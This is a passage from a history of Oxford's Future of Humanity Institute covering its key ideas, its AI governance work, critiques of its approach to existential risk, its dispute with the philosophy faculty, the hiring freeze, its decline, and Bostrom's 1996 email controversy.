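By October 2019 FHI had crammed desks throughout its space in Littlegate House, and people had to stand at research meetings. Interns, summer fellows and academic visitors passed through, and visitors often worked in the main meeting rooms for lack of other space. The staff had named a seminar room after Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983 and may have prevented a nuclear war. A room across the hallway was named after Vasili Arkhipov, who stopped a Soviet submarine from launching a nuclear weapon during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

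Many of the discussions in these rooms included people who worked elsewhere. In 2017 FHI organised a workshop on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI, which led to a widely read report. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was co-written by Shahar Avin of the Cambridge centre, among others, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who were then at the AI company OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. In September 2019 Avin led another workshop in the Petrov room, where participants designed *Intelligence Rising*, a game that teaches players about possible futures of AI and the strategic choices they involve. From 2018 FHI's philosophers could also meet with another group in the same city, the Global Priorities Institute.

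Other organisations hosted some of the most important conferences. The Future of Life Institute held meetings on AI in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017, which FHI staff attended as guests. A team in Berkeley ran LessWrong, the forum where much of the informal discussion took place. Oxford's advantage was daily contact between researchers, since few other places had dozens of people working on these questions in the same corridor. This contact gave Oxford influence, because people choose research topics in conversation, but that influence is hard to measure.

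### Three concepts and how far they spread

FHI was best known for its ideas, one of which was the information hazard, a risk that arises when true information spreads. For instance, a biologist may publish a correct and scientifically interesting method for making a virus more contagious, which could help someone start a pandemic. Bostrom set out a typology of such hazards in 2011. Gregory Lewis and others at FHI, together with the American biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall, later applied it to biotechnology. FHI's researchers also advised other organisations on their policies for handling dangerous information.

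In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas described the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one member of a group can act for everyone. Suppose ten laboratories could each publish the virus method, publication would do more harm than good, and each laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 per cent, even though all of them mean well and none is especially careless.

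Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which each member of a group gives weight to the others' judgement before acting alone. But a lone dissenter is sometimes right, and a strict version of the rule would also hold back a scientist who wants to reveal a danger that her colleagues prefer to keep quiet. FHI therefore preferred, where possible, to build institutions that let the group decide together.

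The vulnerable world hypothesis, from a paper Bostrom published in 2019, is that there is some level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation unless it has the right kind of global coordination. He describes four ways this could happen:

- A weapon of mass destruction becomes so easy to make that small groups or individuals can use it.
- A state gains the ability to destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation.
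- An experiment sets off a disaster that scientists did not foresee, or thought very unlikely.
- Many people each do a small amount of damage, and the total is catastrophic.

For the first case, Bostrom considers extreme remedies, including constant surveillance through "freedom tags", devices with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear and officials would monitor. He says a vulnerable world might need this, but he doesn't claim that ours is certainly one.

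Sandberg writes that FHI's concepts have become "almost commonplace" in discussions of humanity's future, but he gives no figures for these three. The best evidence of popular reach is for the vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom's TED talk on it had more than 2.5 million views by the end of 2021, according to Cremer and Kemp, and he also discussed it on Sam Harris's podcast and in the magazine *Aeon*. Views measure curiosity, but they do not show that researchers or officials reasoned differently afterwards.

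There is firmer evidence for the idea of existential risk itself. In May 2021 Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations of Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers on the subject, against 24 for a 2018 paper that analyses catastrophes in terms of hazards, vulnerabilities and exposure. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, and one reason is that Bostrom's papers are older. His two papers had been in print for a combined 27 years and the 2018 paper for three, so the averages are about 39 citations per paper per year against eight. Bostrom's fivefold lead on this measure is still large, but much smaller than the fortyfold difference in the raw totals.

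Sandberg also claims too much for the institute. He lists twelve concepts that he says FHI invented, including existential risk, astronomical waste (the loss of value from delaying or losing a vast future in space) and differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones). Bostrom had published all three by 2003, and FHI's own closing statement labels the papers "pre-FHI". Most of the others were also circulating before 2017. At its peak, FHI was therefore benefiting from ideas that a much smaller group, or Bostrom alone, had worked out earlier.

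### A new field and a popular book

AI governance is the clearest case of Oxford setting an agenda in the peak years. Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) divides the subject into three parts: the technical landscape, including how fast AI might progress and what it might make possible; the politics of how governments, companies and the public are likely to compete or cooperate over it; and what an ideal system for governing advanced AI would look like. Sandberg writes that with the programme and the agenda "the field had a name, a plan, and a home at FHI".

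Dafoe's team then worked on questions from all three parts. Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report on China's AI capabilities challenged several common beliefs about the country's competition with the United States. Dafoe and Baobao Zhang surveyed American attitudes to AI. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise to share their profits with humanity if those profits became enormous. Stuart Armstrong and Bostrom had given a theoretical reason for such work in an earlier FHI paper with Carl Shulman. The paper models several teams racing to build a powerful AI and finds that a winner-takes-all contest can push them to choose speed over safety.

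FHI's influence was probably greater in AI governance than in any other part of the field, partly because so few people had worked on the subject before. FHI wrote the research agenda, employed the leading team and trained younger researchers. Other academics had studied the law and politics of computing for decades, but Dafoe gave them and the newcomers a list of questions about systems far more capable than those that existed.

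In *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six and considers AI the largest contributor. His best guess for natural risks is at most 0.05 per cent a century, less than a three-hundredth of the total.

Some evidence supports the small figure for natural risks. In 2019 Ord, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall published an upper limit on these risks, based on the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived. If natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes had carried a one in 14,000 chance of extinction each year, the probability of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true annual risk is almost certainly lower. Cremer and Kemp object that this assumes people today are no more vulnerable than people in the Stone Age, which may be false for a society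 that depends on global trade and electricity.

No such record exists for AI or engineered pandemics, and Ord's figures for them are his own judgements. Cremer and Kemp doubt that readers can assess how accurate these figures are, and worry that putting the judgements in numbers makes them look scientific. They also note that journalists often report Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, although it also includes permanent collapse and permanent tyranny.

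*The Precipice* nevertheless reached people in power faster than anything else FHI produced. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. Ord contributed to the UN's *Human Development Report* for 2020 and advised the Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations. Sandberg calls the book the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience, which is debatable because Martin Rees's popular book came out 17 years earlier. But Ord gave officials a vocabulary and a single memorable number that they could use.

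### The charge that a narrow group defined the field

Cremer and Kemp posted *Democratising Risk* on 28 December 2021, shortly after the period it describes. They argue that the dominant way of studying existential risk, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", combines three beliefs. Transhumanists think that technologically transformed people, or digital minds, could have far better lives than ours. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, so they count every additional happy life as a gain. Strong longtermists think that in at least some situations we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

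Suppose ten million billion people could live on Earth in the future, one of the lower estimates that Cremer and Kemp cite. For a total utilitarian, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million is then worth as much, on average, as saving 100 million lives. Settling space and running minds on computers would raise the number of possible lives by dozens of orders of magnitude, and on this view hardly anything we could do for people alive today would be worth as much as reducing the risk of extinction.

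Cremer and Kemp think these beliefs have shaped how the subject is defined. In Bostrom's 2013 account, failing to reach technological maturity (roughly, the greatest feasible control over nature) is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. Humanity could live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology and still count as having suffered one. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would not put that future in the same class as a nuclear war that kills everyone.

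Ord tried to avoid the problem by defining existential risk as a threat to humanity's potential without settling what that potential is. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to aim for. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't identify threats to our potential before we know what it is, and that Ord describes that potential largely in terms of space expansion anyway. They grant that extinction is an exception, since nearly everyone would agree to avoid it. They want researchers to study its causes separately from the ethics of the far future.

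They also argue that the approach affects which dangers receive attention. Specialists in natural disasters usually break a risk down into the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and the effects of their response. They say Bostrom and Ord look mainly at hazards and ask which could kill everyone. Artificial intelligence then ranks high, because nobody can yet rule out a scenario in which it does. Climate change ranks lower, because researchers know more about it and its harm would come through famine, conflict and other disasters it makes worse.

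Another complaint is that the approach takes technological progress almost for granted, so its advocates recommend safer ways of developing AI and rarely consider stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp see no reason to think that governments would find it easier to adjust how fast individual technologies develop than to ban some of them. Their example of a successful ban is the 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research on it.

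Their evidence that a narrow group held these views is partly sociological. They say most of the field was in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, billionaires funded a disproportionate share of it, and analytic moral philosophers dominated its highest levels. They cite a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded, found that 90 per cent were men and the median age was between 30 and 33.

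Cremer and Kemp present the approach as an ideal type, so they do not claim that any one author accepts every part of it. This is reasonable, but it makes their criticism hard to refute, because they can treat any exception as a variation. People within FHI also disagreed widely. Eric Drexler, an engineer at the institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers may have little need for the goal-seeking machines that Bostrom feared, since a collection of specialised AI services could do the same work. Cremer held a post at FHI while she wrote against its founder's ideas.

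Defenders of the Oxford group can also reply that we should expect over-representation. People who care strongly about the distant future will choose to study extinction, while people with other values will study poverty or justice, and a shared interest does not make a field illegitimate. I find this convincing as a defence of research. It is weaker as a defence of policy advice, because Ord and others were advising governments whose citizens had never agreed to their values. Cremer and Kemp emphasize this point most.

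Many of the field's practical priorities would survive without its philosophical foundations, which makes the dispute less important. An engineered pandemic would kill people who are alive now, so nobody needs to believe in posthumans or total utilitarianism to fear one. The foundations still matter for less obvious questions, such as whether technological stagnation is a disaster or how much surveillance a small reduction in risk would justify.

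### Counting the literature

Cremer and Kemp did not measure where the field's researchers worked, but a later study allows a partial check. In July 2024, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, for documents containing the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437 (*The state of global catastrophic risk research*, 2025). They grouped these by bibliographic coupling, which treats documents as similar if their reference lists overlap and gives less weight to shared references that many other documents also cite. After reading samples from the groups, they dropped those that used the phrases in an unrelated sense and reviewed 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

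The results partly support Cremer and Kemp. The most prominent works by citations and the catalogue's relevance score were Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 book he edited with Milan Ćirković, and *The Precipice*. *Superintelligence* had more citations than any of them. Oxford authors clearly stood out on the measure of ideas, and Jehn and colleagues found that researchers in other clusters tend to cite the founding works, probably for their definitions. But Bostrom published the 2002 paper before he moved to Oxford, Ćirković was an outside associate of FHI, and only *The Precipice* dates from the peak years.

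Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, and David Denkenberger of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to produce food after a catastrophe, had published the most documents. Many of the other prolific authors worked at one of those two organisations, at the Cambridge centre or at FHI. The United States and Britain together accounted for about 60 per cent of publications. About 75 per cent of authors were men, and none of the ten most prolific was a woman. These figures show that the field was concentrated in two countries and a handful of institutes, including FHI, rather than in Oxford alone.

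The literature also broadened as it grew from about ten documents a year around 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, with a drop in 2020, perhaps because researchers turned to Covid-19. Texts on foundations and governance were more dominant between 2000 and 2010, while work on AI, climate change, pandemics and food security later made up a larger share. Interest in food security after disasters grew directly out of the founding texts, so part of this growth began with Oxford authors, though others did the work.

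The study's limits affect both sides of the argument. OpenAlex records authors' universities but rarely their institutes, so Jehn and colleagues could not calculate FHI's share of the literature. Their figures also cover every year up to 2024 and do not isolate 2017 to 2020. Kemp co-authored the study, so it is not fully independent of *Democratising Risk*.

The search terms raise a more serious problem. Bostrom introduced one of the two phrases and helped make the other prominent, so a search for them will find people who have read him. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, reports that searches of JSTOR, an archive of mostly humanities and social science journals, produced 66,809 results for "human extinction" and just over 100 for "existential risk". The first number is probably inflated, because it is half the number for "extinction" alone, which suggests the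 search engine accepted any text containing both words. Even so, scholars had written a great deal about the end of humanity without using Oxford's terms.

A broader definition changes the list of leading researchers too. *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles*, an existential-risk ranking, includes David Morrison of NASA's Ames Research Center and R. Grieve of the University of Western Ontario, both for work on asteroid impacts, and the climate economist Richard Tol of the University of Sussex. None of them relied on FHI for research direction. Oxford's share of the field therefore depends heavily on whether we count everyone who studies a possible global disaster or only those who group such disasters together as existential risks.

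### Cambridge, Massachusetts and Berkeley

Several groups that used Oxford's terms still made their own decisions. The Cambridge centre had developed its own approaches by this time. In 2018, Avin and his colleagues classified catastrophes by the critical systems they damage, how the damage spreads around the world, and why attempts to prevent or limit it fail, whereas FHI tended to list hazards one by one. The centre also had a link, independent of Oxford, to a wealthy donor, its co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

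The Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts held conferences and gave out grants. Musk funded most of its first round of grants. It later launched a $25 million AI safety programme with support from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who had attended an FHI workshop on cryptography in 2016. If Open Philanthropy turned researchers down, they could therefore apply elsewhere, although the donors and their advisers often knew one another.

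Berkeley had the strongest claim to independence, because Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, five years before FHI opened. MIRI worked on the technical question of how to give a very capable AI system safe goals. Its staff contributed many of the terms in that discussion, including corrigibility, the property of a system that lets its makers correct it or switch it off. The 2015 paper on corrigibility had three authors from MIRI and one, Armstrong, from FHI.

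The Future of Humanity Institute's publication list includes more such collaborations, among them *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which examines how a system might come to pursue a goal different from the one its developers trained it for. The lead author, Evan Hubinger, worked at MIRI in Berkeley, which had published Armstrong's popular book on AI five years earlier. The two institutes shared authors and problems, so crediting every joint paper to just one of them would exaggerate that institute's role.

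Sandberg describes FHI's role in such work as a stable home that researchers in new fields often visited for discussion and networking. He concedes that others did much of the field-building, which fits technical AI safety well, since companies were also setting the questions there. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), one of the most influential agendas of the period, came from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Among the main topics of the peak years, only AI governance had its agenda, largest team and training in Oxford, though its funding came from California.

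## The dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy, 2018–2022

In 2018 FHI received its largest grant, opened two training schemes and came under a new faculty chair, the philosopher Chris Timpson. Several FHI staff told Ough that relations with the Faculty of Philosophy worsened after Timpson became chair. Timpson declined to comment to Ough. FHI also began to ask much more of the faculty's administrators that year, so it is hard to tell how much the change of chair mattered.

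The faculty has not published its reasons for the limits it placed on FHI. Nearly all public information about the dispute comes from people who worked at the institute and had reason to defend it. But they disagree about who was most to blame, and several criticise FHI's own management, which makes their accounts more useful than one-sided accounts usually are.

### Teaching posts and short contracts

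Bostrom told Ough that the faculty had "a very different cultural mindset". As he saw it, the philosophers appointed someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retired 40 years later, appointed a replacement to teach the same subject. FHI's topics changed every few years. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly, work with companies and charities, and hold conferences without negotiating each step with university officials. A former member of his team told Ough that FHI once lost a recruit because the faculty moved too slowly.

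Bostrom's example is exaggerated, but it helps explain why the faculty struggled. A group of 40 lecturers who each stay for 40 years needs, on average, one new appointment a year. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, mostly on contracts of two or three years. If the average was two and a half years, 16 contracts ran out each year, and each required an extension or a new appointment. Short contracts therefore created far more paperwork per person than ordinary academic posts.

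The faculty and the institute also judged research differently. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said the faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that other scholars cite, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world" (quoted in Ough, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, November 2024). By the faculty's standard, a briefing for ministers or a report on China's AI capabilities counted for little, even if many officials read it.

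This difference grew as FHI's funding improved. In its early years the institute produced dozens of academic papers, partly because its funders expected them. Bostrom never required his researchers to teach, and over time he put less pressure on them to publish in the usual journals. He told Ough that he wanted to give his staff "the smallest possible number of distractions". Donors who attached fewer conditions made this possible. The faculty therefore got less of the work it valued from FHI just as FHI needed more help from the faculty's administrators.

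The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in the same faculty in 2018, is a rough comparison. Ough calls it "less zany" than FHI and "more academically legible", and pointed out in 2024 that it had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. Its survival suggests that the philosophers could accept an institute that depended on outside donors and studied very large questions, provided that it wrote papers they recognised as philosophy. But GPI closed the following year, so its success was limited too.

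Some people at FHI suspected worse motives. One alumnus wondered whether the philosophers resented the institute's fame, and an academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". Neither remark is evidence of what the faculty's officers thought when they made decisions. Ough suggests that FHI's staff found delay especially hard because of Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste", which counts any delay in settling space as an enormous loss. However, the paper concludes that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed, so it gives little reason to be angry about slow grant administration.

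### One small grant

Carrick Flynn, the Yale law graduate who had come to FHI as a volunteer, wrote the 308 emails that became a joke at the institute. In an online reply to Sandberg's report, Flynn wrote that the university had already accepted the grant when he began, and that it took him that many messages to get the money into FHI's account. He said the number was not an exaggeration. Neither he nor Sandberg names the funder or gives the date or size of the grant. Nobody has published the messages, so we can't tell how many dealt with real problems and how many were reminders.

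If each email took five minutes to read or write, the 308 would have taken Flynn about 26 hours, or more than three working days. At £25 an hour that is roughly £640, which is trivial for a grant of £1 million but more than 6 per cent of a grant of £10,000. The faculty's procedures did the most damage to small and urgent projects, which FHI liked to use to try out new topics. The episode also wasted the time of people in the faculty and the central offices, who had to read and answer Flynn's messages.

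FHI coped partly by overworking its administrators. Tanya Singh, who arrived in 2017 and held several senior operations posts, sometimes worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. Flynn, who was there, confirms this. He is grateful to the operations staff for keeping FHI alive, but he wrote that the work later had terrible consequences for their health, families and sometimes careers, and that nobody else should do the same.

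Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator from 2011, agrees about the overwork but blames the institute for much of it. In the same online discussion, he described an attitude of praising people for very long hours "rather than actually investing in fixing a clearly dysfunctional situation". He thinks FHI could certainly have fixed it in his day, but concedes that frustration on both sides may have made that impossible later.

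### FHI as a difficult tenant

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty for four years, gives the fullest account of FHI's own faults. "During my time," he wrote in a comment that Ough quotes, "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." He believes that most of these disputes had little to do with the institute's intellectual independence, and that FHI could have followed the university's procedures, kept its unusual research agenda, and saved its staff a lot of time.

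He supports this with a story from his first months. FHI's staff saw the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who thwarted all their plans. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly to explain what FHI wanted to do, and learned that the institute could do nearly all of it if it followed some process it had been ignoring or told someone who needed to know. Its failure to do so had made a lot of extra work for the administrator. The administrator was soon working overtime to help the institute meet its deadlines, and one Easter Monday he helped solve a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

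Ó hÉigeartaigh is describing his own success, and he had left before Timpson became chair, so his account cannot explain what the faculty did in 2020. It does show that a patient administrator at FHI could once get a good deal of help from the same bureaucracy. He claims to have repaired the relationship only partly, and perhaps only temporarily.

The later offences that Ough heard about were small. Officials rebuked FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of the university's Outlook accounts and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. The rules on email and travel had some purpose. A university is responsible for the personal data in its employees' emails and for their safety abroad, so to a faculty administrator, a researcher who ignored the rules was leaving someone else to manage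 the risk.

Bostrom was badly placed to repair relations with the faculty and, by all the accounts Ough collected, spent little time on them. He spent half of each year in Montreal, where his wife and son lived. In Oxford, he arrived at the office in the afternoon and worked into the small hours. He had organised FHI to protect its researchers from interruptions, and he protected himself in the same way.

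Sandberg admits much of this in the final report. He writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to build a stable relationship with its faculty, and that it several times made serious mistakes by misjudging how others in the university would take its messages. He also says FHI kept the informal habits of a small group for too long, with very few planning meetings and too little delegation. Carla Cremer, a critic of the field and former FHI research scholar, was harsher when she spoke to Ough. She called Bostrom's leadership autocratic and said that his stubbornness, though good in a philosopher, is a poor quality in the head of an institute that has to deal with politics.

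Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, saying he would expect "garden variety incompetence" (another commenter's phrase) in Bostrom's handling of the relationship to be the largest single cause of what happened. Flynn, who also worked at FHI for years, blames Oxford. Their experience covers different periods, which may partly explain the disagreement, since an institute of a dozen people could probably have repaired a relationship that one of 40 could not.

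FHI's size also caused trouble. Ough writes that FHI had outgrown its host, drew more publicity and money than the faculty did, and had far more people from other disciplines than philosophers. He gives no figures, and the size comparison depends on whether one counts all the philosophers who hold college posts. But a philosophy faculty would understandably hesitate to be responsible for biologists, programmers and political scientists whose work it could not judge. In a reflection reprinted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Sandberg compares FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole" and had to either live with the danger from predators or enlarge the hole and upset the neighbours.

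Ough sent the university detailed questions and received a short statement saying that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research". A spokesperson told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the university had taken a "difficult decision" to close FHI, and gave no reasons. Both statements date from after the closure, and neither mentions the hiring limits. The faculty's motives therefore have to be inferred from former FHI staff's accounts of its actions.

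### The forecasting project

The harm from slow procedure was clearest during the Covid-19 pandemic. In early 2020 FHI researchers set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project, led by Jan Kulveit. It gave custom analysis to officials in several governments, and Sandberg says its website reached 10,000 users a day. The team also published a database of countries' measures against the virus. At about the same time, the Blavatnik School of Government, a part of the university five minutes' walk away, published a very similar one. FHI's team had not known that the school was working on it. The duplication suggests that FHI had little contact with some of its neighbours, though it doesn't reflect badly on either group, since everyone was in a hurry.

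After the first wave of infections, Kulveit wanted to expand the project to cover the whole world. His team hoped to combine computer models with the judgement of people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and to warn governments of new waves about three months ahead. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the university could not easily accept the money, partly because the project would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

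The university and the funder each followed a reasonable rule, but together the rules stopped the project. When the team tried to take the money through a charity, the funder would not pay one it had not vetted, and vetting would have taken too long.

Kulveit told Ough that the crisis had moved faster than universities process grants, and he worried that the same would be true of other risks FHI studied. He doesn't claim that anyone at Oxford was hostile. The dates fit his account. The expansion was meant to warn of a second wave, which reached Europe in the autumn of 2020, so the plan had probably failed before the faculty restricted FHI's hiring late that year.

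The consequences of the failure are harder to judge. Some of FHI's staff believe that people died because of it. Kulveit thought his team had the best forecasters, and he may have been right, but governments already had many forecasts in 2020 and were often slow to act on them. Even a very good warning would have saved lives only if ministers had believed it and acted on it.

### The freeze

The Future of Humanity Institute wrote in its closing statement that the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring "starting in 2020". Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university. The dates are compatible, and the difference over who imposed the freeze may only be loose wording, since the faculty acts for the university in such matters. But the two accounts leave open whether anyone above the faculty approved the decision.

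While the freeze was in force, FHI could not hire staff, take on new research scholars or seek new funding. Ough writes that the freeze thawed briefly from time to time "on a negotiated basis", and Sandberg refers to "hiring freezes" in the plural, which fits a ban that the faculty lifted for particular cases and then restored. Open Philanthropy's award of $3.1 million for the Research Scholars Programme in 2021 suggests that the ban on fundraising had exceptions too, unless the two sides had agreed on the money earlier. Nobody has published the terms, so we don't know what FHI had to show to get an exception.

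Ough reports that the freeze came as a shock to FHI, though other restrictions had preceded it. Bostrom told Ough that he wishes he had "pulled the plug" on the institute in 2019 or 2020, when there were already "more rules, dictated limitations, new procedures". In 2019 FHI's staff also listed threats to the institute in a shared document and voted on them. A veteran of the institute recalled that many people put down some version of "administrative headwinds", and that the suggestions included a hiring freeze. If he remembers the date correctly, this was at least a year before the freeze.

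Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and related measures were meant to throttle FHI. The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting on Sandberg's report, called a ban on fundraising extremely unusual and wondered whether the university had harmed its own finances for the sake of academic politics. Another commenter asked what problems at FHI could have driven the faculty to such an unusual step.

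The freeze may have an innocent explanation, since a faculty that cannot process the appointments it already has will want to stop new ones, and has little reason to let an institute raise money for posts that nobody can fill. Sandberg's account partly supports this, because he writes that the faculty had too little administrative capacity for hiring even before it imposed a freeze. But if capacity was the whole problem, the two sides could have used part of the largest donation in the faculty's history to pay for more administrators. Nobody has explained why they didn't. I think distrust on both sides is the most likely reason, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's account suggests that it had been building for years.

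### Why the money stayed unspent

Open Philanthropy's 2018 awards were worth up to £13.3 million over three years, or about £4.4 million a year. That is roughly what FHI had received from its main funders in its first decade. If each post cost £80,000 a year with pension and overheads, FHI would have needed about 55 people to spend £4.4 million a year on staff. It had about 40 at its peak, and other grants paid for some of them. On these rough figures, FHI would not have spent the full awards even without the freeze, which then prevented it from catching up.

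Sandberg says only that "a large part" of the grant remained unspent. One commenter on his report assumed that FHI had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020. That figure is almost certainly too high, because Open Philanthropy had firmly committed less than that by January 2021, and FHI had already been drawing on the grant for more than two years.

The freeze also limited what a donor could achieve through FHI. Open Philanthropy could decide which of the institute's teams should grow, but it could not make the faculty issue the contracts. Philosophers who did not work in the field and had no particular interest in its priorities therefore had some control over its staff and money at Oxford. They lost any say over hiring in the governance programme, FHI's largest team, when it left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions.

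### The appeal to the vice-chancellor

FHI tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to suggest to the vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Ough gives no exact date for the request but places it before August 2021. Staff told him that it was not well received.

FHI had reason to think the request might work, since Open Philanthropy had given the faculty its largest donation ever and universities listen to such donors. But the request bypassed both the faculty board and the divisional board above it, and FHI needed the faculty's administrators every week. It also came from a funder, and academics tend to resist when a donor asks a university to change how it runs its research. If the vice-chancellor had agreed, other institutes with rich backers could have asked for the same.

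### Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter

The faculty soon heard criticism of Bostrom from inside FHI as well. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. He addressed his resignation letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read it, calls the tone gentle and conciliatory. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but wrote that FHI had suffered because Bostrom delegated badly, did not care to put effort into communicating with staff, and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university.

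The letter eventually reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm". He blamed a habit of extreme openness among effective altruists, and said it "set us back administratively by about a year". Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that he had written the letter hoping to help FHI towards "the best version of itself", and that the world had lost "somewhere special".

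Bostrom's reply, as Ough reports it, addresses the harm he says the letter did but not its criticism. The criticism is credible because Sandberg and Ó hÉigeartaigh make much the same points, and the three men held different jobs. Bostrom may also be right about the harm. If FHI was negotiating exceptions to the freeze case by case, it needed the faculty to trust its director to keep agreements, and a senior colleague had written that he neglected the relationship. But it's difficult to see how anyone could estimate the delay at a year, or what FHI would have gained in that year without the letter.

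### Shrinking to the size of 2017

FHI had moved in May 2021 to Trajan House, a former school building on the edge of Oxford, which it shared with GPI, CEA and several other charities. The new offices had nothing like the whiteboards where its researchers used to argue, and boxes sat unopened for months. Senior staff came in less often. The building had a nap room, but university regulations barred FHI's staff from using it because they were still university employees.

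The freeze shrank FHI quickly because its contracts were so short. At its usual rate of turnover, a staff of 40 that could not replace anyone would lose about 14 people in eighteen months, even if nobody resigned. People also resigned, and the governance team left as a group. Sandberg most regrets the loss of the junior researchers, whom he calls a promising and diverse cohort. Many had joined through the training schemes, and FHI could no longer offer them a next post.

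By the time Singh left in June 2022, FHI's headcount had fallen back to what it was when she arrived in 2017. According to Ough, the faculty replaced her with a seconded part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its own website that year.

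## The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, 2022–2024

When Tanya Singh left in June 2022, FHI still had a famous director, several senior researchers and a large unspent grant, but few people to run it and no reliable way to replace anyone who left. The institute lasted another 22 months. According to Ough, its seminars and salons were tailing off by that autumn. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told him that "it felt like FHI was dying a slow death".

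FHI's short contracts limited how long it could survive the freeze. Even a researcher who signed a three-year contract just before the freeze began would have needed an extension by late 2023, when the faculty decided against any more renewals. Sandberg wrote in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024) that the high turnover had kept opportunists away but "really bit us once we could not hire".

With far fewer staff, FHI continued to research subjects that few others studied. In 2022 Bostrom and Carl Shulman published propositions about digital minds, meaning AI systems or copied human minds that might have experiences. Robert Long led a programme on the same subject, and in 2023 Patrick Butlin and colleagues used scientific theories of consciousness to examine whether AI systems could be conscious. A workshop in Oxford that year brought back many of the people who had attended FHI's first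 meeting on copying brains into computers in 2007.

For a few months in 2022, some of the staff also hoped that Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, would become a donor. He was planning to spend heavily on longtermist causes, and people from FHI made trips to the Bahamas, where he lived. Toby Ord was apparently one of the few who hung back. FTX collapsed that autumn, and Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged the reputations of people associated with him. FHI probably lost little money it could have used, since the faculty had barred it from fundraising.

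### Bostrom's email of 1996

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an old email on his website with an apology. He had sent the email in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old student in London, to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists. He explained in *Apology for an Old Email* that someone was searching the group's archives for embarrassing material and that he wanted to "get ahead of this". Sandberg linked to the document on Twitter, which Bostrom didn't use. Ough dates the link to 9 January, but *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 11 January.

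The email was part of a discussion about offensive ways of speaking. Bostrom wrote that he liked blunt statements, and that the more repugnant a statement sounded, the more it appealed to him, provided it was correct. His example was a sentence claiming that black people are less intelligent than white people, which he said he thought was true. He added that he did not dislike black people or think it right to treat them badly. He then wrote out a racial slur to illustrate what he thought most people would hear if he said the sentence. The College Fix, an American news site about universities, quotes a passage in which he called it laudable to get people used to offensive truths, "but be prepared that you may suffer some personal damage".

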